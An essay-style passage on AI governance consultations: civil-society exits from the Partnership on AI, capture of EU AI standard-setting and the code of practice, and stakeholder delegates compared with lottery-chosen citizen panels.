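Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a forum for companies, researchers and civil society. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human-rights groups, according to VentureBeat (2020). That month the digital-rights group Access Now resigned after about a year as a member.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had joined to influence corporate behavior, but had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's work could never be compatible with that position.

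If companies ignored civil society, the Partnership was failing at its purpose. Its not endorsing a ban on facial recognition is a different complaint. A group that wants a ban can't expect an endorsement from a forum that includes Amazon and Microsoft, which both sold the technology, so the lack of one isn't necessarily participation-washing.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programs for only two years. She said its work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but wouldn't say which. Two years is a short time, but outsiders couldn't check her claim without knowing which companies she meant.

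The best argument for staying was the record of other members. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and EFF all belonged to the Partnership while they led or supported campaigns for bans on facial recognition, so membership hadn't silenced them. Amazon and Microsoft did pause sales of the technology to American police in June 2020, but this was during the largest protests in US history. However, the Partnership published its members' names but rarely revealed which of them had contributed to a position paper, so readers could easily credit Access Now with a paper it had no part in.

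In 2023, after Access Now had resigned, the Partnership published guidance on AI-generated media, with OpenAI and TikTok among the first supporters. The guidance was voluntary and had little to do with what Access Now had asked for, so it isn't evidence that the resignation worked.

### Refusing to take part

Some groups refuse to take part from the start. In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on its AI strategy, in what it called a "national sprint". More than 160 organizations and experts signed a letter of protest, according to BCCLA (2026), a civil liberties association in British Columbia. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group whose director signed the letter, reports that the signatories wanted a longer deadline, a rewritten survey and a more representative task force. They refused to validate what they called a "facade for manufacturing consent for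 a harmful preordained agenda".

BCCLA complained that the questions favored economic benefits over harms and that AI, not officials, was assessing the answers. Both problems could reflect participation-washing, but they could also reflect a government in a hurry. The critics set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which took submissions until 15 March 2026, according to *People’s Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation* (Carolino, 2026). Its organizers then sent the submissions to officials and parliamentary committees, so the critics kept arguing with the government without endorsing its process. Despite the boycott, the government still received thousands of submissions.

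Two members of OpenAI's child-safety coalition also resigned in 2026, but because they hadn't known who was paying for it.

### A member who stayed and complained

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write ethics guidelines for AI. Two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to propose "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

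The final text of April 2019 had no red lines. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta report Metzinger's account that industry members pushed to remove the term. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC, who was also a member, said the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, was responsible. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their associations, ten came from organizations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and four were ethics experts. Both accounts come from members who lost the argument, but they agree, and anyone can check that the term is missing from the final text.

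Metzinger didn't resign. He told an event at the European Parliament in March that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated", according to his slides (Metzinger, 2019). After publication he called the guidelines a compromise he wasn't proud of, though still the best text in the world on the subject, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also accused companies of "ethics washing", prolonging a debate about ethics to put off binding law. This accusation has some support, because the group had suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines.

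But the guidelines didn't stop EU legislators from adopting the AI Act in 2024. It bans some social scoring and restricts how police can use live facial recognition in public. It doesn't cover military AI, so it leaves out the limit Metzinger wanted on autonomous weapons. Many people campaigned for the rules that passed, so Metzinger can't take the credit, but delegates who lose an argument in an advisory group can still see it succeed elsewhere later.

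### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Leaving hurts an organization that needs their money, and complaining can show it what is wrong. Complaints work better when people could credibly leave, but if leaving is too easy, those who care most leave first instead of complaining. Loyalty keeps them around long enough to speak up.

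Hirschman was also wary of staying too long. He discussed officials in President Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as the house skeptics, listened politely, and carried on with the war. This let the doubters feel they had done their duty and their colleagues feel they had heard both sides. A delegate who objects at every meeting of an AI company's advisory board can end up in the same position.

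Delegates differ from Hirschman's customers in what they achieve by leaving. A family that leaves a bad school escapes it, but the groups that left the facial-recognition talks didn't take anyone out of range of the cameras. Their exit didn't reduce the companies' revenue either, though it did remove some of the appearance of agreement. Their exit also differs from those Montanaro discusses, in which people abandon a group that claims to speak for them.

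The argument for leaving goes roughly like this:

1. A respected group's participation makes a decision look more acceptable, whatever the group said.
2. The group should take part only if the people it speaks for end up better off than if it left.
3. This process won't change anything that matters to them.
4. So the group should leave.

Premise 1 is weaker if the group can object in public, as Metzinger did. If it has promised confidentiality, its name lends support to the decision while its objection stays secret. A group would therefore be wise not to join any process that forbids it to publish its dissent or its reasons for leaving.

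The bigger gap is between steps 3 and 4, because people can end up worse off after a group leaves even if the group was achieving nothing. If the tenants' union leaves, the company might invite a "renters' forum" that landlords pay for, and announce that tenants support the score. The union would then do some good just by occupying the seat. On the available record, no compliant consumer group took the empty places in 2015, so Bedoya could call what remained an "industry" process. The case for leaving is strongest when the departure is visible and no plausible replacement can take the group's place.

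If the company has treated the union as the tenants' representative, the union also gives up the tenants' seat when it leaves, and they may not want to lose it. The union should ask them beforehand what would justify leaving, just as it should consult them before making a concession.

### When a threat to leave works

A threat to leave is credible when the group could leave and still pursue its goals. A tenants' union needs other ways to fight, such as courts, newspapers or legislators, and it shouldn't depend on the company's money. Naming a specific condition also helps. "We'll leave if you publish without answering our letter" is easy to test, while "we'll leave if you don't take tenants seriously" lets both sides pretend the condition hasn't been met.

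Even a credible threat to leave fails if giving in would hurt the other participants more than losing the group would. The EU expert group is an example. According to Klöver and Fanta, two of its academic members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over a section on long-term risks, including AI systems so intelligent that they become independent of people. The section was reduced to a footnote. This did not hurt industry, and many members already thought such risks unrealistic. The privacy groups, by contrast, were asking companies to get permission from everyone whose face they scanned, and the companies let the groups leave.

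A threat to leave doesn't necessarily serve the people affected. Two members with no mandate from the public used such a threat to get the warning about long-term risks cut, and by 2026 company leaders were giving similar warnings.

Outsiders sometimes press members to threaten to leave. In July 2020, advocacy groups urged five members of Facebook's Oversight Board to demand real authority immediately or publicly step down, according to Accountable Tech (2020). The members had given up little by then, since the board hadn't started work, but they also had good reason to see what it could do first.

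### Did leaving change anything?

A later change in the right direction is not enough to show that a departure worked. It helps to know what the organizers would have accepted before the departure. NetChoice's 2015 list is useful here because the final text matched it so closely that the walkout seems to have had hardly any effect on the content. Other good evidence would be a new rule on consent soon after the walkout, a memo that mentions the walkout, or a change in how NTIA ran its next talks. The departing groups had hoped for a rethink of the whole method.

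California offers better evidence that refusing can work, since legislators there passed a stronger law after child-safety groups rejected OpenAI's deal with Common Sense Media. But they had also passed a chatbot bill the year before and might have acted anyway.

### Rights to contest a decision

The tenants' union could avoid much of this dilemma if it could challenge the company's decision without an invitation. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people should be able to challenge AI companies' decisions this way, as they can challenge government decisions through courts and ombudsmen. For this to work, they argue, people need to be able to organize, power has to be divided so that the company doesn't judge complaints against itself, and critics need information that doesn't come from the company.

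In the tenants' case, the union would need enough money and members to bring a complaint, a regulator or court to hear it, and an independent audit of whether old evictions predict unpaid rent. It could then complain again when the company changed the score, but it can walk out only once.

An Illinois law requires companies to get permission before they collect someone's facial data, and lets people sue if they don't. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had failed to get a consent rule in the NTIA talks, sued Clearview AI under that law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database of faces to most private companies in the United States.

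Contesting a decision has its own drawbacks. Lawsuits are slow, and someone usually has to suffer the harm first, whereas a delegate involved in the decision might prevent it. The union also can't sue over a rule that is unwise but legal. And a company can keep a complaints procedure for show, advertising appeals that never overturn anything, though outsiders can at least ask how many appeals succeeded and who decided them.

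## Capture of consultations and the rules meant to prevent it

Capture occurs when a well-resourced party steers a public process toward its own interests and away from those the process exists to serve. Unlike participation-washing, where the consultation can't affect the decision, a consultation with real influence gives powerful parties a reason to take it over.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often shape their own regulation, partly because a rule matters a great deal to each firm and very little to each member of the public. This is often true of AI rules. A requirement to document training data might cost a developer millions, while few users would read the draft.

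### What a critic would have to show

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for testing whether hiring software discriminates against older people, which the law forbids.

If a vendor writes in to argue that one test a year is enough, that is ordinary lobbying, and anyone who wants monthly tests can write in too. If the vendor's engineer explains that the software never records applicants' ages, so testers will need other data, the committee is getting industry expertise. It should ask an outsider to check the claim, but not ignore it. If eight of the twelve committee members work for vendors, the vendors dominate numerically, which makes capture easier. But the eight might disagree with each other, and those whose products already pass a strict test might want their competitors to face one.

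Vendors have captured a committee if they get it to adopt a test that almost any product passes by controlling the drafting or the votes, rather than by giving good reasons.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a demanding test for regulatory capture in 2013. Adapted to consultations, it requires a critic to show that:

1. the process had a purpose that the critic didn't invent, such as one written into a law;
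2. the result moved away from that purpose and toward the interests of a particular party;
3. that party worked to bring this about;
4. its money, numbers or access made the difference, so that better arguments don't explain the result.

Accusations of capture often show only that a company lobbied and got something it wanted. Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, writes that industry groups such as DigitalEurope shaped the language of the EU's AI Act to favor innovation and growth, but doesn't identify a passage that changed because of them. The hardest part is proving that access made the difference, because that requires knowing what the committee would have done without it. Successive drafts, minutes and attendance lists help, if the committee publishes them.

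### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The AI Act requires AI systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and education, to have proper risk management and human oversight. It leaves the details to a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21. Once the European Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the Act. The committee may therefore decide, in practice, how much bias the law allows.

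JTC 21 doesn't publish its membership. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members from LinkedIn and other public sources. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% combined), 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. The researchers saw no reason to think the list was skewed, but consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise this kind of work.

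Only national delegations vote on the drafts. Four organizations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment can take part without voting. Each country's standards body decides its position in its own committee, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, until "you realise they all have the same line manager". On the British committee, 2 of 89 members came from civil society, and on the Dutch one, 30 of 52 came from industry.

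In its first reply, in January 2025, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority, called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said civil society had clearly more experts in this work than in other safety work. In February 2026 it gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't check the results because they are on a private platform.

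The two counts don't necessarily conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry. Counting them as independents instead lowers industry's share of the 143 from 55% to 38%. Outsiders can't tell which label is right, because consultants don't have to say publicly whom they work for.

One dispute comes closer to meeting the test for capture. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and according to an anonymous expert, large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it. The Act is about risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but the standard defines risk in terms of the organization, so a firm could have weighed harm to people against its own profits.

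But the push failed. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and diverge from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's requirements on quality management. The dispute delayed the quality management work by more than a year, and some participants suspected that the companies wanted the delay.

### The code of practice

The 13 independent experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took comments from about 1,000 participants in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). This should have made the code harder to capture, but the companies that make the models also met the experts who chaired the drafting in workshops that other participants couldn't attend.

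Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which draws on interviews and lobbying papers, sets out its argument with the German campaign group LobbyControl that tech companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules in the EU's AI Code of Practice. The two groups also prepared a complaint that consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). As the drafting neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

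Meeting developers separately makes sense because they have to follow the code and only they know what their internal tests can measure. The question is whether these meetings changed the text.

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies would have to deal with. By the third draft, in March 2025, it had moved to a list of risks that companies need only consider, and the final code of July 2025 didn't restore it. Companies had lobbied for a lighter code, so the change is consistent with capture. But the drafters may have moved discrimination for a legal reason, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and small models can discriminate too. The evidence of unequal access is fairly good, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

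CCIA Europe, a tech lobby group, complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden" on AI providers, and Meta refused to sign it. These objections are only weak evidence against capture, since lobbyists have a reason to complain about whatever rules remain.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, defended the process differently. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. She was inviting AI companies to sign the code at the time, so critics could reasonably cite her statement to support their own case.

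### What three governments did with the answers

Governments can also mishandle a consultation without anyone capturing it. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The American consultation was about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Australia's was about responsible AI in general, and Colombia's was about a national AI roadmap. The table shows the number of published responses.

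| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 9 days |
| Individuals | 241 | 161 | 1 |
| Business | 39 | 136 | 18 |
| Universities and think tanks | 25 | 66 | 42 |
| Non-profits | 17 | 65 | 3 |
| Government and other | 4 | 19 | 9 |
| Total | 326 | 447 | 73 |

Australia received 510 responses and kept some confidential. Colombia heard from about one person in 700,000. Its ministry released the draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The US agency asked 52 detailed sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

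Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry told the researchers that it had analyzed the comments carefully and used relevant ones, but the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark any changes. The US agency's report didn't explain how comments had influenced it. It recommended against restricting open models for now, which many anonymous commenters would have welcomed, but that doesn't show that their comments had any effect.

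Australia did better. It held roundtables and a virtual town hall, then published a response that linked people's concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, though an expert group is a much weaker measure than a new rule.

Businesses sent a minority of the responses in each of the three countries, so the study doesn't suggest that companies captured the consultations by flooding them. But a count of responses can miss earlier influence. Colombia consulted academics, industry leaders and others before it asked the public.

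### Fifty briefs and ten thousand letters

Suppose a ministry asks whether a person should have to check every job application that AI software rejects. Fifty employers and software vendors send detailed briefs opposing the idea. A jobseekers' campaign gets 10,000 real people to send the same letter: "A person should check every rejection, because the software can't explain itself."

If the ministry counts responses, it will find that 99.5% want the rule and require a check every time. But as with the net neutrality comments, the count mostly measures campaigning. A large employer could have asked its staff to send 20,000 letters opposing the rule.

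If the ministry weighs arguments, it will find one in the 10,000 letters and perhaps only three or four in the 50 briefs, because most of the briefs repeat a trade association's points. The best argument in the briefs is about cost. A check takes 15 minutes, so a supermarket chain that rejects 200,000 applicants a year would need 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff. The officials think both sides have a point, so they require a check only when a rejected applicant asks for one, which neither side had proposed. If one in twenty asks, the chain needs 2,500 hours, or about one and a half staff.

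If the ministry gives each interest one vote, the result depends on how it lists the interests. If it lists employers, vendors and applicants separately, employers and vendors would outvote applicants two to one. If it combines employers and vendors as "business" and adds trade unions, applicants would probably win by the same margin.

| Method | Result | How to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Count responses | Check every rejection | Organize more letters |
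| Weigh arguments | Check on request | Hire better analysts |
| One vote each for employers, vendors and applicants | No checks | Get the ministry to list your side twice |
| One vote each for business, applicants and unions | Check every rejection | Get the ministry to add an ally |

The voting rules of a consultation can let a minority control it, as they did in France in 1789. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, recall that Louis XVI gave the clergy, the nobility and the commoners one vote each, although the commoners were at least 97% of the population. The clergy and nobility could together outvote them on everything.

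Weighing arguments is the best of these methods for writing a sensible rule, but it favors people who can pay someone to make their case. The ministry can partly correct for this by doing its own work to find the best version of the letter writers' argument. It could ask the 50 companies how often a human check overturns a rejection, since they may know this and applicants don't. It can also take the letters as a sign that many people care. But if it wants to know what the public thinks, it should commission a survey.

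### The safeguards and what they miss

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise federal agencies to have a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view. They must also normally meet in public and keep minutes the public can read. A similar law for JTC 21 would reveal who was in the room and make officials defend the small share of seats that civil society holds. But the Act doesn't define balance. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused to decide a complaint about the makeup of a trade committee because the law gave it no standard to apply. A balanced membership list is also little guide to who does the work. An officer on one national AI standards committee said that about 20 people follow its work and at most five write the text.

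Corporate Europe Observatory asked for JTC 21 to adopt rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude engineers who work for AI developers. This is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to a rule requiring balanced membership, which would keep the engineers and add other people.

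The AI Act has its own balance rule, which requires that commercial and non-commercial interests both have a fair share of the seats on its Advisory Forum, where CERMI sits. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), members adopted rules of procedure at the forum's November 2026 meeting and elected a co-chair from each side: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a non-profit, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. This makes it hard for industry to control the agenda alone. But the forum can only advise, and it adopted its rules more than two years after the Act came into force, when the standards were already late.

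A balanced forum can still confuse people about whom its members represent. Lukáš Benzl, who heads the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, won a seat. Czech voters didn't choose him, but Brejlová reported in *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* that he would represent the Czech Republic and that the country would have a voice in the forum.

Disclosure of funders and employers would expose the colleagues who pose as seven national viewpoints and the consultant who, like a front group, speaks for a hidden client. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing, without consent, who else took part or whom those people work for. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the EU's top court had ruled in favor of public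 access to finished standards but hadn't decided about minutes or lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews standards properly before approving them. Anjinho still suggested ways for the Commission to push for more openness. Disclosure has limits, since seven people who openly work for one company still have more influence than one person from a consumer group.

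Paid participation helps groups that couldn't otherwise afford to attend. Each year the EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) an average of €366,000 and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. The money seems to help, since the small-business body leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness. But payment doesn't give them a vote, and a non-profit participant said it took nine months just to get access to documents. Groups might also hesitate to criticize the institution that pays them, though ETUC's Natalia Giorgi evidently didn't when she said publicly that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations".

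Officials find it harder to ignore a good argument when they publish their reasons, as Australia's response shows. If Colombia's ministry had been required to list the comments it accepted and rejected, the public could have seen whether it used them. But officials who have spent a year talking mainly to companies may sincerely find the companies' reasons the most convincing. It would help to publish every draft with a list of the meetings held since the previous one, so that outsiders could compare the changes with who had met officials.

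An independent chair prevents a company from controlling the text directly, which matters because whoever writes the first draft has a big advantage. Among the international AI standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, Corporate Europe Observatory identified the editors of seven, and six of them represented companies. The code of practice had independent experts instead, but the complaints about it concerned who could meet them and who supported their work, which can leave even an honest chair hearing mostly from one side.

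Term limits stop one person from running a committee for decades. The Advisory Forum's new co-chairs serve for two years. But a large company can replace one employee with another who holds the same views, while a charity may have only one person who understands the procedures. A fairer rule would limit how long one organization can hold a chair and let its experts stay on as ordinary members.

Standards bodies also hold a public enquiry, in which any interested party in a member country can comment on a draft, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Commenters can catch a bad clause, but the enquiry comes after the committee has settled the structure, and commenters need time to read a technical draft.

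The academics Karen Yeung and Shaw would go further and have the Commission write the standards itself when a digital product causes serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this for AI but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. If it did write them, companies would lobby the Commission instead, as they did over the code of practice. But the Commission has to answer requests for its documents, and the European Parliament can question its officials, so critics would have a better chance of finding out who changed a rule and why.

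## Stakeholder delegates compared with citizens chosen by lottery

A company can fill a standards committee with its own employees, but not a panel of citizens chosen by lottery. A lottery gives no organization a seat, so nobody has to decide which organizations deserve one.

Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, reviews 289 such processes for the OECD. In a common version, organizers mail invitations to 10,000 to 20,000 randomly chosen people, then use quotas to draw a balanced panel from those who accept. Experts and stakeholder groups brief the panel. The most elaborate kind, the citizens' assembly, has 90 members on average and meets for about 19 days over 11 months. A citizens' jury has about 34 members and meets for about four days.

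### What each method promises

Suppose an ambulance service wants an AI voice agent to answer its non-urgent calls, and needs a rule for how long the agent waits before hanging up on a silent caller. The service could ask delegates from the paramedics' union, a charity for people who stutter and the company that makes the agent, or it could ask 100 residents chosen by lottery.

The delegates know things that most residents don't. The charity knows that some people who stutter go silent for several seconds in the middle of a word, and the company knows how a longer wait affects the queue. Delegates are also harder to mislead. Kahane, Loptson and colleagues (2013), in *Stakeholder and Citizen Roles in Public Deliberation*, point out that organized groups can often tell real influence from token consultation and notice slanted briefing papers, while newcomers to a subject depend heavily on what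 the organizers give them. Organizations can keep campaigning after the meetings end. The union can also promise that paramedics will work with the agent, if its members have authorized it to, which no randomly chosen resident can do.

The residents find it easier than the delegates to change their minds. Someone who arrives thinking that three seconds is plenty can hear the charity's case and switch to ten without justifying it to a board or a donor. Kahane and colleagues add that refusing to budge isn't always a fault in a delegate, since it may be one of the few ways a weak group can protect itself.

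The lottery also gives everyone an equal chance, but only of being invited. *Fair Enough?* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2024) reports that the people who accept tend to be better off, more interested in politics and firmer in their views on the issue than the average citizen. Quotas can only select among the people who reply. If few people without a degree do, the organizers have to fill that quota from those few, who are probably unusually interested in politics.

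Discussion seems to help participants, whoever they are. *How Deliberation Happens* measured participants' reasoning in 19 forums and found that it improved in the vast majority. The biggest influence was whether the organizers spent time building a group with shared norms of good discussion. Without this group building, knowing that the result would directly affect policy could make reasoning about a complex question worse. An AI company that gives a panel real power over a technical rule should therefore allow time for group building.

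Panelists chosen by lottery don't depend on a funder for their jobs, as a charity's staff do. But someone still pays for the invitation letters, facilitators and experts, so a funder can influence the organizers instead.

Neither method gives anyone authority to decide for the public. Brown (2006), in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation*, argues that random selection gives panelists a "lay authority" to contribute their own experience and judgment, but not to act on behalf of others. A resident chosen by lottery can't consent to a rule for other callers, and the charity can't consent for the people it speaks for without asking them.

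### Who is missing from a random panel

About 1% of adults stutter. If the organizers draw 100 people purely at random, the chance that none of them stutters is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, the chance that the draw includes no one from that group is about 90%.

| Size of panel | Nobody from a 10% group | Nobody from a 1% group | Nobody from a 0.1% group |
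|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 5% | 75% | 97% |
| 100 | Almost never | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost never | 5% | 74% |

Even when the 100-person panel includes someone who stutters, it will often include only one. The chance that a panel includes two or more is about 26%. A lone member can't show the panel that people who stutter disagree with each other, and the others may treat that member's views as those of the whole group. This happened to Ambor, the student in Salkin's example whose classmates all turned to her.

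Stratified selection uses quotas to remove luck from the representation of each category the organizers choose. It can ensure that about half of a 100-person panel are women and, if the organizers counted stuttering as a category, that one member stutters. But a group that makes up 0.1% of the population would be entitled to only a tenth of a seat, and organizers usually stratify on only a few traits.

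Reserved seats can give small groups more seats than their share of the population. Three seats out of 100 would be three times the share of people who stutter and 30 times the share of a 0.1% group. This is easy to defend if the group has far more at stake than everyone else, as people who stutter do in the rule about silences. But if 20 small groups got three seats each, they would take up 60 of the 100. Somebody also has to choose the groups, which brings back the kind of judgment the lottery was supposed to avoid. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports that a European research project wants assemblies to take account of people who face several disadvantages at once. This is sensible because advocacy groups tend to neglect such people, but it makes the list of possible groups much longer.

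Including members of a group doesn't guarantee that their concerns will be discussed, either. In 2001 and 2002, a Canadian royal commission on the future of health care held twelve one-day discussions among people with no ties to an organized group. According to Kahane and colleagues, some Aboriginal people took part, but the organizers recognized that their voices were marginal, and the discussions hardly touched on Aboriginal health. The commission had expected that this was likely, so it also held a separate forum for leaders of Aboriginal organizations, community representatives and people from the Aboriginal health system. Its final report included a chapter on Aboriginal health that drew attention to a crisis. The Assembly of First Nations welcomed this but criticized the commission for not recommending an immediate increase in funding.

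### What the comparisons found

Very few studies directly compare delegates with ordinary citizens. In the best known, *Turning up the Heat* (2007), Hendriks, Dryzek and Hunold used German cases to compare forums of partisans, such as delegates from interested organizations, with forums of lay citizens. They judged each kind on the quality of its discussion, its legitimacy and its political impact.

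The citizens' forums did well on discussion but could fall short on legitimacy with outsiders and on influence over policy, roughly as a skeptic would expect. Surprisingly, forums of partisans could also have serious problems with legitimacy and influence. Organizers often invite delegates because their organizations can help get a decision adopted, so this finding weakens one of the main practical arguments for delegates. But a forum might also have little influence because of its topic or sponsor, and a few cases from one country aren't enough to separate those causes from the effect of who took part.

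Kahane and colleagues drew on earlier research, their own experience and a four-hour video workshop between 24 researchers and practitioners in Canada and Australia. They describe why organizers choose stakeholder delegates or citizens chosen by lottery, but they don't test which works better. They call the evaluation of such designs "a major gap".

In one of their examples, from the Canadian city of Edmonton, stakeholder delegates and citizens chosen by lottery considered similar subjects. In 2010 about 250 people from businesses, environmental groups, Aboriginal organizations and other bodies attended workshops that fed into the city's environmental strategy, which the council adopted in 2011. In late 2012, 56 residents met for six days to make recommendations about the city's climate and energy plans. By then the city had committed to becoming carbon neutral. The two groups answered different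 questions, so nobody can tell whether they would have disagreed.

None of this work gave a panel of delegates and a panel of citizens the same question, evidence and time. An AI company could run this comparison without much trouble. It could ask 40 delegates and 40 residents to write the rule about silent callers, then ask several hundred people who stutter which version they prefer, without telling them who wrote each one. This would show which panel better served the people most affected, but not which had more right to decide.

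### Which kind of body the public accepts

Survey experiments test legitimacy in the sociological sense of public acceptance. Goldberg (2021), in *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, asked 167 students in Stuttgart to judge citizens' forums that differed in their design and powers. Some could only advise officials, who would edit the advice. Others could publish recommendations unedited, send a proposal to a referendum or make a binding decision. The students wanted highly representative forums with little power.

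This is weak evidence about the general public, since students aren't typical. They had also read arguments for and against such forums, including a philosopher's argument against giving the forums power, so their answers are better informed than most people's would be. The reading may also have made some of them more cautious.

Paulis and colleagues studied the climate assembly that Luxembourg's government set up in 2022. They told respondents how well the assembly represented particular groups and asked whether they would accept its recommendations. On the whole, this information made little difference. But people who had been neutral or skeptical about such assemblies became more willing to accept the recommendations when they learned that this one represented groups fairly, especially their own. Supporters of assemblies became less willing to accept them when they learned that it represented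 groups unfairly.

Earlier studies that Paulis and colleagues review found that people's acceptance depends most on whether they like what the panel recommends. Choosing the panel by lottery therefore probably won't get people to accept a company's rule if they hate it. Both experiments tested forums of ordinary citizens, so they can't show whether the public would accept a panel of delegates more or less readily than a panel of citizens.

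### Lottery panels on AI

In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked randomly selected residents whether and how the county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 people met over three weekends and wrote 35 recommendations on topics such as privacy, transparency and human oversight. The county council says it will consider adopting them into law. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* adds that the assembly considered more than 50 proposals, so members rejected some.

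The non-profit organizer, Civic Genius, mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 by hand to social service organizations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. Barrett and Greene, who write about state and local government, report that it chose 40 people and that most took part. If KNKX's count of 29 is right, more than a quarter dropped out, so the final panel may not have kept the balance of the original 40. A purely random panel of 29 would include no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population about three times out of four.

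The county also includes three federally recognized tribes, as the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* notes. A lottery might select tribal members as individual residents, but it can't seat a tribe's government. To hear from the tribal governments, the county would have to talk to them separately.

Organized interests can still influence a lottery panel through the people who advise it. In Snohomish, residents worked in small groups with experts on AI technology, its uses in government and its ethical and environmental effects, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Twenty-nine people who are mostly new to a subject will find it hard to recommend something that no expert mentioned. Organized interests can also influence the assembly's evaluation. FIDE North America, which promotes such assemblies, advised on the design and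 agreed to evaluate the process, so it would be judging its own advice.

About 65 Brussels residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 for a citizens' assembly on responsible and sustainable digital technology. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, says that FARI, an AI institute run by the city's two main universities, is one of the assembly's expert advisers. Two of its staff will advise residents and help analyze their proposals. FARI is a non-profit whose staff know a lot about citizen participation, but an institute whose mission is AI for the common good may be less likely to suggest that the city should use less AI. This wouldn't matter much if the organizers also invited a group that favors using less AI.

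California opened an online program to every resident in May 2026 instead of using delegates or a lottery. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support as making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. An open invitation lets anyone speak, but the people who respond may be very different from those who don't.

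### A citizens' track at the United Nations

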